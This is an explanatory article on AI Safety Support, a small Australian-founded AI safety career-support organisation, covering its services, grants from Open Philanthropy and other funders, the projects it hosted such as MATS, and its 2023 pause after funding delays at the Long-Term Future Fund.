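# Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Safety Support and the organisation's 2023 shutdown

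## What AI Safety Support did and who paid for it

AI Safety Support was a small organisation that helped people enter AI safety, the research field that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded it in 2020 and registered it in Australia. They gave career advice, ran online events and matched newcomers with mentors. In July 2023 the organisation announced an "indefinite pause", though its legal entity, the charity AI Safety Support Ltd, continued to support projects that other people ran.

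Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It is among the largest funders of AI safety work. Its known grants to AI Safety Support Ltd paid for those hosted projects, while the known general funding for AISS's own services came from three other funders.

AISS did field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and helping them become useful there, as distinct from doing the research. Open Philanthropy calls this "capacity-building". Its call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, lists training and mentorship programmes, events, groups and written resources among the things the grantmaker has funded. Almost everything AISS offered would fit on that list.

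A funder can pay for such work through general support, which an organisation may spend on anything it does, including salaries and running costs, or through a project grant, which pays for one named programme or piece of research. The difference matters here because a charity can hold a large sum in project grants and still be unable to pay its administrative staff.

### Founding and legal forms

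According to its November launch post (AI Safety Support, 2020), AISS began as a website in May 2020 and that October became an incorporated association, a simple legal form for Australian clubs and small non-profits. Its stated purpose was to fill gaps in the "AI Safety career pipeline" by giving practical help to early-career researchers and people changing careers. Both founders had previously run similar events, including AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research in teams.

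AI Safety Support (AISS) had no legal entity of its own when it made an early appeal for money, so it also asked for a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that would receive and administer money on its behalf. Two donors, one in Canada and one in the United States, had promised to give if their donations were tax-deductible. By November, Rethink Charity was accepting tax-deductible donations for AISS, and AISS later offered the same service to others.

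The money was mainly for the founders' salaries. Both had been spending most of their working time on AISS, one since April and the other since June, and they wrote in the launch post that they could not keep this up alongside other jobs. They could hardly charge for their services, since the people they helped were mostly students with little or no income. AISS was also short of cash when it launched, because a "large-ish" donation the founders had been counting on was late, with no new date.

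The charity was founded later, in 2020 according to CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile that draws on the Australian charity register, but the accounts it reproduces start in 2021. For 2023, it lists ten volunteers and the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff. Those figures cover the whole charity, so fewer people may have worked on AISS's own services.

### The services

Anyone new to AI safety could book a call with either AISS founder to talk through what to do next. The founders said in the launch post that they did not have all the answers, but thought they could offer "a better map of the career landscape". They later called this career coaching. CivicGraph reports the principle behind it as "helping instead of vetting", meaning that staff helped people who asked without first making them prove their worth.

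The online Discussion Days, which started in June 2020, were for people who already had research ideas or wanted to hear other people's. By November there were two in most months, one timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas and the other for Asia, the Pacific and Europe. Each lasted three and a half hours and consisted of a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussion. Speakers could bring unfinished work. AI Safety Support reasoned in the early appeal that live talk suits early ideas better than writing does, and that blog posts and papers come afterwards. The founders saw the events as a complement to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work.

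AISS set up mentoring as an experiment. Mentors wrote down what they could offer and mentees what they wanted, and AISS planned to pair them in December 2020 for a start in January. A third-year doctoral student or an independent researcher with a few publications could be a mentor, because AISS argued that the field was so young that such a person was already senior to most people in it. Mentees needed no qualifications, though AISS warned that the more experienced they were, the harder it would be to find someone who knew more. Whether there would be a second round depended on how many people signed up for the first.

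Andrei Alexandru set up the AI Alignment Slack, a group of online chat channels, and AISS helped it grow. Members used it to follow up on the Discussion Days, find study partners and discuss their subfields. One channel was for applicants to graduate school. AISS hoped that students interested in safety would coordinate and end up in the same doctoral programmes, where they would have company.

Several of the services directed people to other resources. AISS sent a newsletter. Linsefors built "Lots of Links", a page of links to reading lists, courses, research agendas, organisations, funders and job boards, which Linsefors was still updating occasionally in December 2024. A shared calendar of online events dated from 2020, and in January 2023 Hepburn announced aisafety.training, a listing of events and training programmes. Hepburn later added email alerts, which subscribers could receive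 daily or weekly.

In December 2021, AISS announced free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. AISS held that researchers' welfare was a means to good research. On that view, coaching on sleep or concentration served the same purpose as a reading list.

It is hard to say how many people used these services, because AISS gave no count of calls or newsletter subscribers in its launch post, when there was little yet to count, or when it announced the pause. One commenter on the pause announcement said they had used the fiscal sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and Slack, and found them all "super helpful". Another thought AISS had mattered most to people without a close connection to the field's "inner circles", who had nobody else to ask. People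 who comment on a farewell post are mostly those with something to be thankful for. The comments show that the services had grateful users, but not how many, or how many would have found their way into the field without help.

### The 2021 survey of career bottlenecks

AISS tried to measure the need it was meeting by running a survey in early 2021 on what held people back from AI safety careers. The founders had planned the survey earlier but put it on hold until they had money for at least a year. AISS asked people what information they were missing, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety, and invited them to write a wish list.

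Linsefors never published a full analysis. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* gives the fullest breakdown, separating respondents in industry from those in academia. 89 people from industry and 31 academics answered the question about what would help, while 38 and 27 respectively answered the one about missing information. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. People in industry cared more about jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials that employers would recognise. They also worried more about funding than the academics did, which surprised the analyst. One reason may have been that many of them would have had to give up a salary.

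The respondents were not a representative sample of would-be researchers. Linsefors wrote in a comment on the analysis that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could. She estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. That may be why industry outnumbered academia almost three to one on the question about help.

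Linsefors replied to survey respondents who had left an email address, then posted her replies as AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*. Respondents asked how to get into the field, or wished for a community to work with, a more experienced collaborator or relief from "executive function issues". For most of these requests she suggested somewhere to go, often one of AISS's own services (a call, the Slack, the events or a health coach). She left out the wishes she had no useful answer to, so the post makes the needs look easier to meet than they were. She told respondents who wanted decent pay and job security that junior researchers generally do not get job security, and invited anyone with "access to lots of money" who wanted to change this to get in touch.

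One result directly supports the case for a service like AISS. Linsefors estimated from memory that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help or resources that already existed but that they did not know about. The range is very wide, and she had an obvious stake in the answer. Even at the low end, though, one respondent in five only needed to be told where to look, which is inexpensive to do but requires paid staff.

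### The general grants

The largest early grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In the first half of 2021, six recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, the donors decided how far to defer to each recommender, and software did the calculations. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 from Tallinn, formally to Rethink Charity, for "General support of AI Safety Support". This was the median size among Tallinn's 27 listed grants.

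The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and any recommender could veto a public endorsement. So at least one recommender was probably excited about AISS and none vetoed its endorsement, but the panel as a whole may not have been enthusiastic. The fund also warned that some listed grants might fall through for practical reasons. The AISS grant is still on its list of recommended grants, so it was probably paid, though the listing does not prove this.

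In July 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-financed fund that makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, awarded $25,000 to "AISS Inc". Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) say in *July 2021* that the grant was for six months' salary for Hepburn "to continue providing 1-on-1 support to early AI safety researchers" and to "transition AI Safety Support". Their report gives two payout dates, July and 2 October 2021. The later one may be the date of the report itself, which they say was substantially delayed.

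This was general support only in a loose sense. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, said that AISS had an "unclear future" and that the money was to support Hepburn whatever became of it. He thought Hepburn was doing good work and would have been disappointed to see him take a day job, which Hepburn expected to have to do without the grant. The LTFF was willing to fund a field-building organisation when it believed in one. In the same round it gave $177,000 towards turning the Centre for the Governance of AI, until then part of Oxford University, into an independent non-profit for field-building in AI governance.

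It is odd that Hepburn was facing the prospect of a day job only months after a $200,000 grant recommendation. The larger grant may not have arrived yet, or the uncertainty may have been related to Linsefors, who left AISS a few months after the survey "under pretty bad circumstances" that she said were not the fault of anyone working there.

Some of the people judging AISS had roles with more than one of its funders. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and co-wrote the LTFF report. The LTFF also received $675,000 from Tallinn in that round. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, worked for Open Philanthropy. She cautioned readers not to take an LTFF grant, or the lack of one, as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

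The remaining $200,000 came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. EA Forum lists it among the money AISS had received by July 2022, citing the Future Fund's list of grants, but doesn't state its purpose, so classing it as general support is an inference. The grants list is also weaker evidence of payment than a receipt would be, and it is unconfirmed whether AISS had received the whole sum when FTX went bankrupt that November. AISS did not mention losing or returning FTX money in its pause announcement.

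A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes reclaim past gifts, especially those made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. For FTX, that period began around 11 August 2022, so money that reached AISS by July would have fallen outside it. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the general deadline for such claims has passed, but includes a warning, probably hypothetical, for holders of large grants outside the United States. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees hurt by the collapse change careers.

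The three grants total $425,000 and were awarded within about a year and a half. AISS also received small donations, and the grants were only a fraction of the money that passed through the charity. The register figures, presumably in Australian dollars, show revenue of $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023. By then gifts from the public, on which the founders had once relied, had shrunk to $896. CivicGraph (2026) shows that AI Safety Support Ltd passed on most of the new money as grants ($2.1 million in 2022 and $4.7 million in 2023), nearly all of it abroad, and ended 2023 with net assets of $27,000.

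## What Open Philanthropy's grants paid for

Open Philanthropy's two known 2022 grants to AI Safety Support Ltd (AISS) funded projects run by other people. In April, Open Philanthropy recommended $42,000 to expand Jaime Sevilla's research group, which studied trends in machine learning. In November, it recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Neither grant was for AISS's coaching, events or newsletter, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a general-support grant to AISS in any year.

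The evidence that no such grant exists is good for 2022 and patchier for 2021. Open Philanthropy made dozens of grants in 2022 for AI risk and for the growth of the effective altruism community, and only these two went to AISS. For 2021 the best record is the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It lists nothing for AISS in September 2021 or in the entries for parts of August, October and November. A grant earlier that year or in December remains possible, but it would be surprising, because EA Forum's *AI Safety Support* lists AISS's funders up to July 2022 and includes only the three general grants from other funders. That list also omits the $42,000 for Sevilla's group, so either that grant was overlooked or the list excludes money for hosted projects.

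Open Philanthropy did give general support to other field-building organisations at the time. In June 2022 it gave $2,009,000 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and in September it gave AI Safety Hub $235,000 for start-up costs. It is unclear whether AISS ever asked for general support.

### The full list

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $42,000 | Jaime Sevilla's research on trends in machine learning |
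| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | MATS, third cohort |
| April 2023 | $408,971 (originally $443,716), shared among three recipients | Owain Evans's research on situational awareness in AI models |
| May 2023 | $146,165 | ARENA, a technical training course |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | MATS, fourth cohort |
| *July 2023* | | *AISS announces its pause* |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | MATS, winter 2023–24 |
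| January 2024 | $617,000 | Participants in the Astra Fellowship |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | MATS extension |

Some rows combine several awards. The November 2022 and June 2023 rows each cover three grants, and the May 2024 row covers two.

Evans's research tested whether AI models have situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of what they are and what circumstances they are in. Open Philanthropy divided the money among AI Safety Support Ltd, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. The money was for salaries, office space and computing, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the split. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* gives the lower total and dates the change to September 2025.

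ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning skills to people interested in AI safety. The $146,165 grant was one of two that Open Philanthropy made for the course at about the same time. The other, for $223,569, went to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The Astra Fellowship pairs independent researchers with experienced advisers for a two- to three-month project, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* describes the $617,000 as support for the participants. The last grant in the table let up to ten MATS mentors and scholars continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. That is about $71,000 each if all ten places were filled.

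Open Philanthropy published very little about any of these decisions. The text on Sevilla's group is two sentences long, one giving the amount and purpose and the other the focus area. The MATS texts are a little longer because they describe the programme and mention the previous grant. None of them assesses AISS or explains why the money went through this charity. Open Philanthropy went on using AI Safety Support Ltd for two and a half years, so it was presumably satisfied with how the charity handled money, but this isn't evidence of what it thought of the coaching.

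### How much went to MATS

MATS received most of the money, however the grants are counted. The only uncertainty is how much of the shared grant for Evans's research went to AI Safety Support Ltd. The table below gives totals without that grant and with all of it, at the revised amount, and the true figures lie between the two.

| Period | Total without the shared grant | MATS share | Total with the shared grant | MATS share |
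|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | $2,967,005 | 93.7% | $3,375,976 | 82.3% |
| After the pause | $4,440,807 | 86.1% | $4,440,807 | 86.1% |
| All grants | $7,407,812 | 89.1% | $7,816,783 | 84.5% |

Using the original amount for the shared grant would raise the total before the pause to $3,410,721 and lower the MATS share to 81.5%.

Open Philanthropy gave the charity more money after the pause than before it. Its largest single entry for the charity came ten months after Hepburn announced the pause. This fits Hepburn's statement in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* (2023) that the pause should not affect any of the charity's other projects.

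Open Philanthropy also funded MATS through other organisations. The first known grant for the programme, $195,000 in November 2021, went to BERI, as did $1,008,127 in April 2022, according to Good Ventures. Conjecture received $457,380 in October 2022 for the London part of the programme. In November 2022, when AI Safety Support Ltd received its $1,538,000, BERI received $2,047,268. Open Philanthropy also made a separate grant to BERI for the fourth cohort. BERI then received another $2,641,368 for what Open Philanthropy called its "collaboration with AI Safety Support" on MATS. That grant was probably made in November 2023, since its description, like that of AI Safety Support Ltd's $732,631 grant, refers to earlier support in June. If so, BERI received more than three times as much as AI Safety Support Ltd in that round.

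The LTFF also paid for MATS. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list a $316,000 grant, awarded in June 2022 on an application from Victor Warlop. They do not say which charity, if any, held the money, so the grant cannot be added to AI Safety Support Ltd's total. At the time, MATS lasted eight weeks and had seven mentors, who worked with their scholars in a shared office in Berkeley.

Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the grant, argued that junior researchers had had very few chances to try alignment research. Many had found mentors through cold emails or at conferences. MATS created more such positions, had more qualified applicants than places, and left the "vast majority" of its fellows pleased with the experience. Parikh was puzzled that more research organisations did not run large internship programmes, and guessed that MATS was better at looking after its fellows than an organisation running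 a small programme for the first time. The one disadvantage he saw was that MATS fellows had fewer natural routes than interns into a job with a manager.

Parikh argues for mentoring at scale, with a selective intake and well-known researchers as mentors. AISS's mentoring had much looser entry requirements. Parikh's argument also does not settle whether AISS's career calls were worth funding.

### How hosting worked

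AI Safety Support Ltd did not publish its fiscal sponsorship terms, but other sponsors in the field have described the usual arrangement.

The project's leaders first approach a sponsor. According to CivicGraph, AISS had no application process, and people with an idea emailed one of the founders. The sponsor behind *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* begins with a call about the work, its funders and its start date, and accepts only projects that expect to spend at least $100,000 a year. Sevilla's group might not have qualified with its $42,000 grant alone.

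A project's leaders normally find their own funder, which then awards the money to the fiscal sponsor. Some American grantmakers will pay only organisations that US tax law recognises as public charities, according to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* explains that under Model A, a common form of sponsorship, the sponsor has ultimate control of the project's assets and is responsible for its debts.

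The sponsor then spends the money on the project's behalf, hiring the project's staff as its own employees or contractors, running the payroll and paying the bills. It may also sponsor work visas. AISS hoped to be able to do this in Britain within a year or two. One person who had been discussing it with AISS said in a comment on the pause that losing the prospect might affect their decision to move there.

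Finally, the sponsor keeps the books, makes the tax and regulatory filings, and regularly tells the project's leaders how much they have spent and how much is left. The sponsor usually charges a fee for its services. The leaders still direct the research and recruit and manage their team.

AI Safety Support Ltd's role in MATS may have been narrower than this. On its *Financial Transparency* page, MATS says that BERI was its fiscal sponsor before 2024 and does not mention AI Safety Support Ltd. Open Philanthropy described a "collaboration" between the charity and the programme's organisers. One plausible explanation is that BERI employed the staff and ran the programme's finances, while AI Safety Support Ltd paid the scholars' stipends. This fits the charity's accounts, which record most of its spending as grants, nearly all of them sent abroad. The Astra money was also for individual participants.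 However, this explanation is an inference that no grant description confirms.

### Whether hosting could have paid for the coaching

The sources don't show whether AI Safety Support Ltd charged a hosting fee. A fee would have mattered to AISS because a sponsor can generally spend whatever fee income is left after administrative costs as it likes.

Other sponsors' rates suggest what a fee might have raised. The sponsor with the $100,000 minimum charges about 7% of a project's spending. Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor Hepburn later started, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. At Ashgro's rates, the Open Philanthropy grants made before the pause, excluding the shared one, would have produced about $148,000 to $297,000 in fees. The LTFF's 2021 grant for Hepburn's salary was $25,000 for six months, so even the lower figure could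 have paid for some coaching.

That sum overstates what AISS could have had, because the work of paying dozens of people in several countries takes up much of the hosting fee. The June 2023 grant, which accounts for more than 40% of the total, also came only a month before Hepburn announced the pause, and by then AISS had already been inactive for "a while". Hepburn also may not have wanted to charge MATS more to pay for something else.

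The charity's accounts do not settle the matter. According to CivicGraph, AI Safety Support Ltd had expenses of about $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.6 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. Subtracting the grants it passed on leaves roughly $900,000 in each year. That remainder could include AISS's own salaries, some of them paid from fees, but could equally be bills for hosted projects. The charity built up almost no reserve, with a deficit of $337 in 2022 and a surplus of about $30,000 in 2023. At the end of 2023 it held $1.2 million in assets and nearly as much in liabilities, probably because most of the money was already committed to projects.

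A project grant can sometimes help an organisation's other work even without a fee. An organisation with flexible money can ask a funder to pay for its most attractive project, then spend what it has saved on something the funder likes less. Parikh raised this in the same LTFF report when he discussed a grant to Conjecture for a workshop in Japan. He thought that this and his other doubts made the grant only about a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been.

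This effect was probably small for AISS. A grant for a project frees an organisation's other money only if the organisation would otherwise have paid for the project itself. AISS could never have paid for MATS, so Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million for the programme freed no money for career calls.

A project grant could also pay for one of AISS's own services. Bergal and colleagues list an $80,000 grant that the LTFF awarded to Hepburn in February 2022 for health coaching for people working on AI safety. The grant almost certainly paid for the free coaching that AISS had announced two months earlier. Open Philanthropy could have funded an AISS service in the same way, but it is not known to have done so.

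### What became of the hosted projects

Sevilla's group became Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of advanced AI. In June 2022, two months after the $42,000 grant, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1,960,000 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Open Philanthropy gave it another $6,922,565 in general support in 2023. The small grant through AI Safety Support Ltd seems to have helped the group grow before it had a large grant of its own.

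The LTFF report describes a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom, whom a referee ranked among ARENA's top three participants, for independent research on how a type of AI model makes decisions. The grant shows that a funder treated performance on the course as a reason to support someone, but one strong graduate does not tell us much about the course as a whole.

The Astra Fellowship belonged to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, which advertised the first round in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*. The fellowship is still running, with a cohort from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

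MATS reports a similar figure. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an advertisement for a later round, the programme has trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded an organisation in the field. One of these organisations is Leap Labs, whose founder Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 from the LTFF largely because of research she had done at MATS. Both programmes choose strong applicants who already want to work in AI safety, so many of them would probably have found such jobs anyway, and the percentages don't measure how many did so because of the programmes.

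MATS also gained its own legal entity, MATS Research, an American charity that has operated independently since 2024, but it did not leave AI Safety Support Ltd at once. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records the $2,381,609 awarded to AI Safety Support Ltd in May 2024. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 awarded to the new charity a month later for the same two rounds. AI Safety Support Ltd therefore received about 41% of the money for those rounds, and it also received the extension grant that October. MATS evidently still had a use for AI Safety Support Ltd, perhaps to pay stipends.

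According to its published donations, MATS received $3,000,000 of the June 2024 award that month and the remaining $382,029 in November. Long gaps between award and payment are one reason the award dates of AI Safety Support Ltd's grants cannot be matched with its yearly income.

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave MATS Research $23,648,000 in general support over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. The wiki marks this entry as having failed a source check, but MATS's own list supports the amount. It shows a July 2025 payment from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's current name) of $11,823,980, which is $20 less than half the grant.

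## How the money ran out in 2023

Hepburn announced AISS's "indefinite pause" on 30 July 2023, in a post of fewer than 200 words. He expected that he would never post it if he waited until he had written a longer explanation. Most of what outsiders know about the end of AISS therefore comes from his replies to comments and his later writing. LTFF, whose decision he had been waiting for, is not known to have given its own account of the application.

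### From the application to the announcement

Hepburn had applied to LTFF, which had funded his work twice before, for money to keep AISS running. He did not say when he applied or how much he asked for. AISS ran out of money while he waited for an answer, and its services stopped without an announcement. By 30 July they had been on pause "for a while". When a commenter asked whether LTFF had declined the application, Hepburn replied that LTFF still had not decided and that funding would no longer help.

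The wait was presumably much longer than usual. Bergal and colleagues put LTFF's median response time at 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, but a median does not show how long the slowest decisions took. In *Uncommon career advice*, a later set of notes on careers and funding, Hepburn recalled losing a lot of sleep over the application. He did not know when it would be acceptable to send another follow-up email, and he did not want to seem pushy to the person deciding whether he kept his job.

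The pause applied only to AISS's own services. Hepburn called it a pause because AISS might reopen, possibly with someone else in charge. The EA Forum's topic page, last edited in May 2024, describes the organisation as shut down. The AI Alignment Slack stayed open because it had not been much of a burden to moderate, though Hepburn wanted someone else to take it over. AI Safety Support Ltd also carried on with its hosted projects, and Hepburn could not spend their grants on career calls.

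### Lack of money and burnout

One commenter wrote, without giving a source, that as far as they knew AISS had shut down "100% because of lack of funding". They added that restarting it would not be easy, because people who don't get paid tend to find something else to do.

Hepburn wrote in the announcement that lack of funding was only part of the reason for the shutdown and that he was not looking for offers. Another commenter asked whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, and Hepburn answered yes to both. He explained that even if someone had funded AISS in full, he would not have wanted to be running it the next time it needed money. He later said that not wanting to be an applicant again was a core part of his decision.

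These accounts overlap, because much of the burnout seems to have come from the search for money. A prompt grant from LTFF would probably have kept AISS open for at least as long as the grant lasted, but by August it would have gone to a founder who had already decided to leave. Hepburn later thought that he had given up without realising it while he was still waiting for the decision.

It is harder to say how long AISS would have survived if a grant had arrived promptly. If that grant had covered only six months, as LTFF's did in 2021, Hepburn would soon have had to apply again.

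### The donor who was waiting for LTFF

A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn talked to a private donor who could have funded AISS for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because LTFF had not decided whether to fund AISS. The donor assumed that LTFF had plenty of money, and took its silence as a sign that it knew of some problem with AISS.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that LTFF had not yet decided whether to fund AISS, and that the delay was due to a shortage of money. He concluded that LTFF would already have rejected AISS if it had been below the fund's normal standard. Had he known about the shortage earlier, he could have told the donor, who might then have helped AISS, LTFF or both.

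An invented example shows how much the donor's assumption mattered. Suppose there are 200 applications, 100 for sound projects and 100 for doubtful ones. Before hearing anything about LTFF, the donor would give each project a 50% chance of being sound. If LTFF has plenty of money, it approves most sound projects quickly and hesitates mainly over the doubtful ones. Suppose 20 sound projects and 60 doubtful ones are still waiting after a few months. A waiting project then has a 25% chance of being sound (20 out of 80).

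If LTFF is short of money, it can still reject weak applications at no cost, but it has to keep many good applicants waiting. If 80 of the sound applicants and 10 of the weak ones are still waiting, the chance that a waiting project is sound is 80 out of 90, or about 89%. The donor should therefore draw opposite conclusions from LTFF's silence in the two cases, even though it looks the same in both.

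The second figure depends on LTFF rejecting weak applicants promptly. If 40 of them were also still waiting, the chance would be 80 out of 120, or about 67%. That is still much higher than 25%, but a cautious donor might want to know more before paying for a year of someone's work.

Hepburn's interpretation fits what LTFF published. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of grants above its funding bar, the minimum rating at which it would normally pay. If AISS was among them, LTFF thought it worth funding but preferred other projects. That would have answered the donor's worry about hidden problems, though it would not have been a strong endorsement.

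The donor's money might not have saved AISS for long either. AISS was probably already on pause by the time of the conversation, and Hepburn may have given up without realising it. A year's funding might have given him time to find a successor, but he did not say he would have looked for one.

### Why LTFF was short of money

LTFF spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, according to Bergal and colleagues, enough for about one more month at that rate.

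LTFF's income was much lower than its spending. In an August 2023 update, EA Funds, which runs LTFF, estimated that the fund would receive about $120,000 a month from donors over the next six months. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for each dollar donated, which would bring the total to about $360,000 a month. LTFF would still have needed about $640,000 more each month to fund every project it thought worth funding.

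Applications to LTFF had also been growing, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. At the end of 2022 LTFF raised its funding bar because less money was available across the field. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The managers later raised the bar again because they worried about running out of cash.

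LTFF also had few people to read the applications. Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, and Caleb Parikh, then the only full-time employee of EA Funds, appealed for donations at the end of August in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). LTFF and EAIF each had around five managers at a time and received about 1,000 applications a year. Most managers had other jobs, and many did the work for free. Zhang and Parikh saw an advantage in managers having other jobs, because people who work in a field can judge its projects better, but it left LTFF with little capacity to deal with a surge in applications.

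The collapse of FTX made the shortage worse. When its Future Fund closed, many organisations had to look for money elsewhere. Linch and calebp thought this was probably the main reason donations to LTFF were low, since donors had many more appeals to choose from. They also blamed falls in technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which had left some donors with less to give. The collapse cannot explain all of the pressure, because applications had already roughly doubled in 2022 and FTX did not fail until November.

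Some of the competition for LTFF's money came from participants in MATS, the largest project that AI Safety Support Ltd hosted. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, said in the appeal that many of them were applying for money to continue their research. He considered their applications urgent and better than usual. A fund that was ranking projects against one another would have had to compare these applications with AISS's, though nobody has said that they pushed AISS's down the list.

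The shortage eased soon after Hepburn's announcement. By 13 September LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, and Open Philanthropy's contribution brought the total to $3.3 million. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, although it could spend only about $550,000 a month against a target of $1 million. An applicant on hold in July therefore had a better chance six weeks later, if they could wait that long and still wanted the grant.

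### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy had been one of LTFF's main funders. In February 2022 it awarded EA Funds $7,783,000 to pass on to projects that EA Funds chose. It is unclear how this was split between LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism movement. That August, Open Philanthropy gave another $573,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses. Bergal and colleagues estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022, while Linch and calebp put the share at 40%.

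The two organisations also shared staff. Bergal and the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund worked for both. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy supervised both employees and sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy staff proposed separating the two organisations. EA Funds agreed, hoping that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Under the plan announced in August, Bergal would step down as LTFF's chair by October, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with the two-for-one match. The match would last six months and provide up to $3.5 million to each fund, so LTFF needed $1.75 million from its donors to receive the full amount. It had raised this by 21 December, according to a comment under the EA Funds update.

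Zabel wrote in the update that Open Philanthropy wanted to increase the effect of donations from people who had judged the funds for themselves. She warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement, and said that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other projects in Open Philanthropy's portfolio. EA Funds acknowledged that because of the change, it would have to spend much more time raising money and expected to reject some promising applications for lack of funds.

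None of this shows that Open Philanthropy caused AISS to close. AISS had run out of money before the match began, and the match gave LTFF more money than it would have raised from donors alone. There is also no sign that Open Philanthropy had a say in AISS's application.

Open Philanthropy may have affected AISS indirectly through its funding of LTFF. LTFF put grants on hold because it was uncertain about its future income, and by then its managers probably knew they could no longer count on a fixed grant from Open Philanthropy. A larger fixed grant in the spring might have let LTFF approve more of the applications it was holding. But LTFF also had low donations and more applicants, and no source identifies which of these delayed the AISS decision.

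The financial separation was only partial. Open Philanthropy was still paying for EA Funds' operations two years later, according to its *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025). The two grants for these expenses totalled $602,000.

### LTFF's reply to complaints about delay

Hepburn commented under the August update that his experience with EA Funds was a "significant part" of his decision to close AISS. He added that he might one day find the courage to say more in public. Someone replying for the fund said they were sorry and asked him for feedback.

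LTFF managers Linch and calebp listed slow responses among the fund's weaknesses and wanted to cut the median response time from about four weeks to two, with 95% of applicants hearing back within four. But in a response in *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, EA Funds called it "very unreasonable" to single it out when other grantmakers were just as slow or slower. It pointed to a comment by Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of traditional charity fundraising and thought two months was comparatively fast.

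That may be a fair defence of LTFF's average speed, but Hepburn complained mainly about uncertainty. He would rather wait 85 days for a decision promised in 90 than 35 days for one promised in 30, because an applicant who knows the date can look for other money or take another job in the meantime. Hepburn thought that publishing a median made the uncertainty worse, since someone who has waited a few days longer than the median cannot tell whether the decision is late. LTFF could have told him with little effort that it was short of money and had put his application on hold. The private donor lacked the same information.

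Other applicants told Hepburn they had had similar trouble. Some had received LTFF grants more than once but decided not to apply again, and at least one had drafted a post about it but did not feel comfortable publishing it. These reports are weak evidence of how common the problem was, since people with complaints were the most likely to contact someone who had just complained. They do suggest that public comments understate the problem, because applicants have good reason not to criticise a fund they may need again.

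LTFF's managers have since decided to close the fund. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF* explains that they have other work they consider more valuable, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally complicated. A new fund with a similar purpose has replaced it at EA Funds.

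## What the case teaches about funding support services

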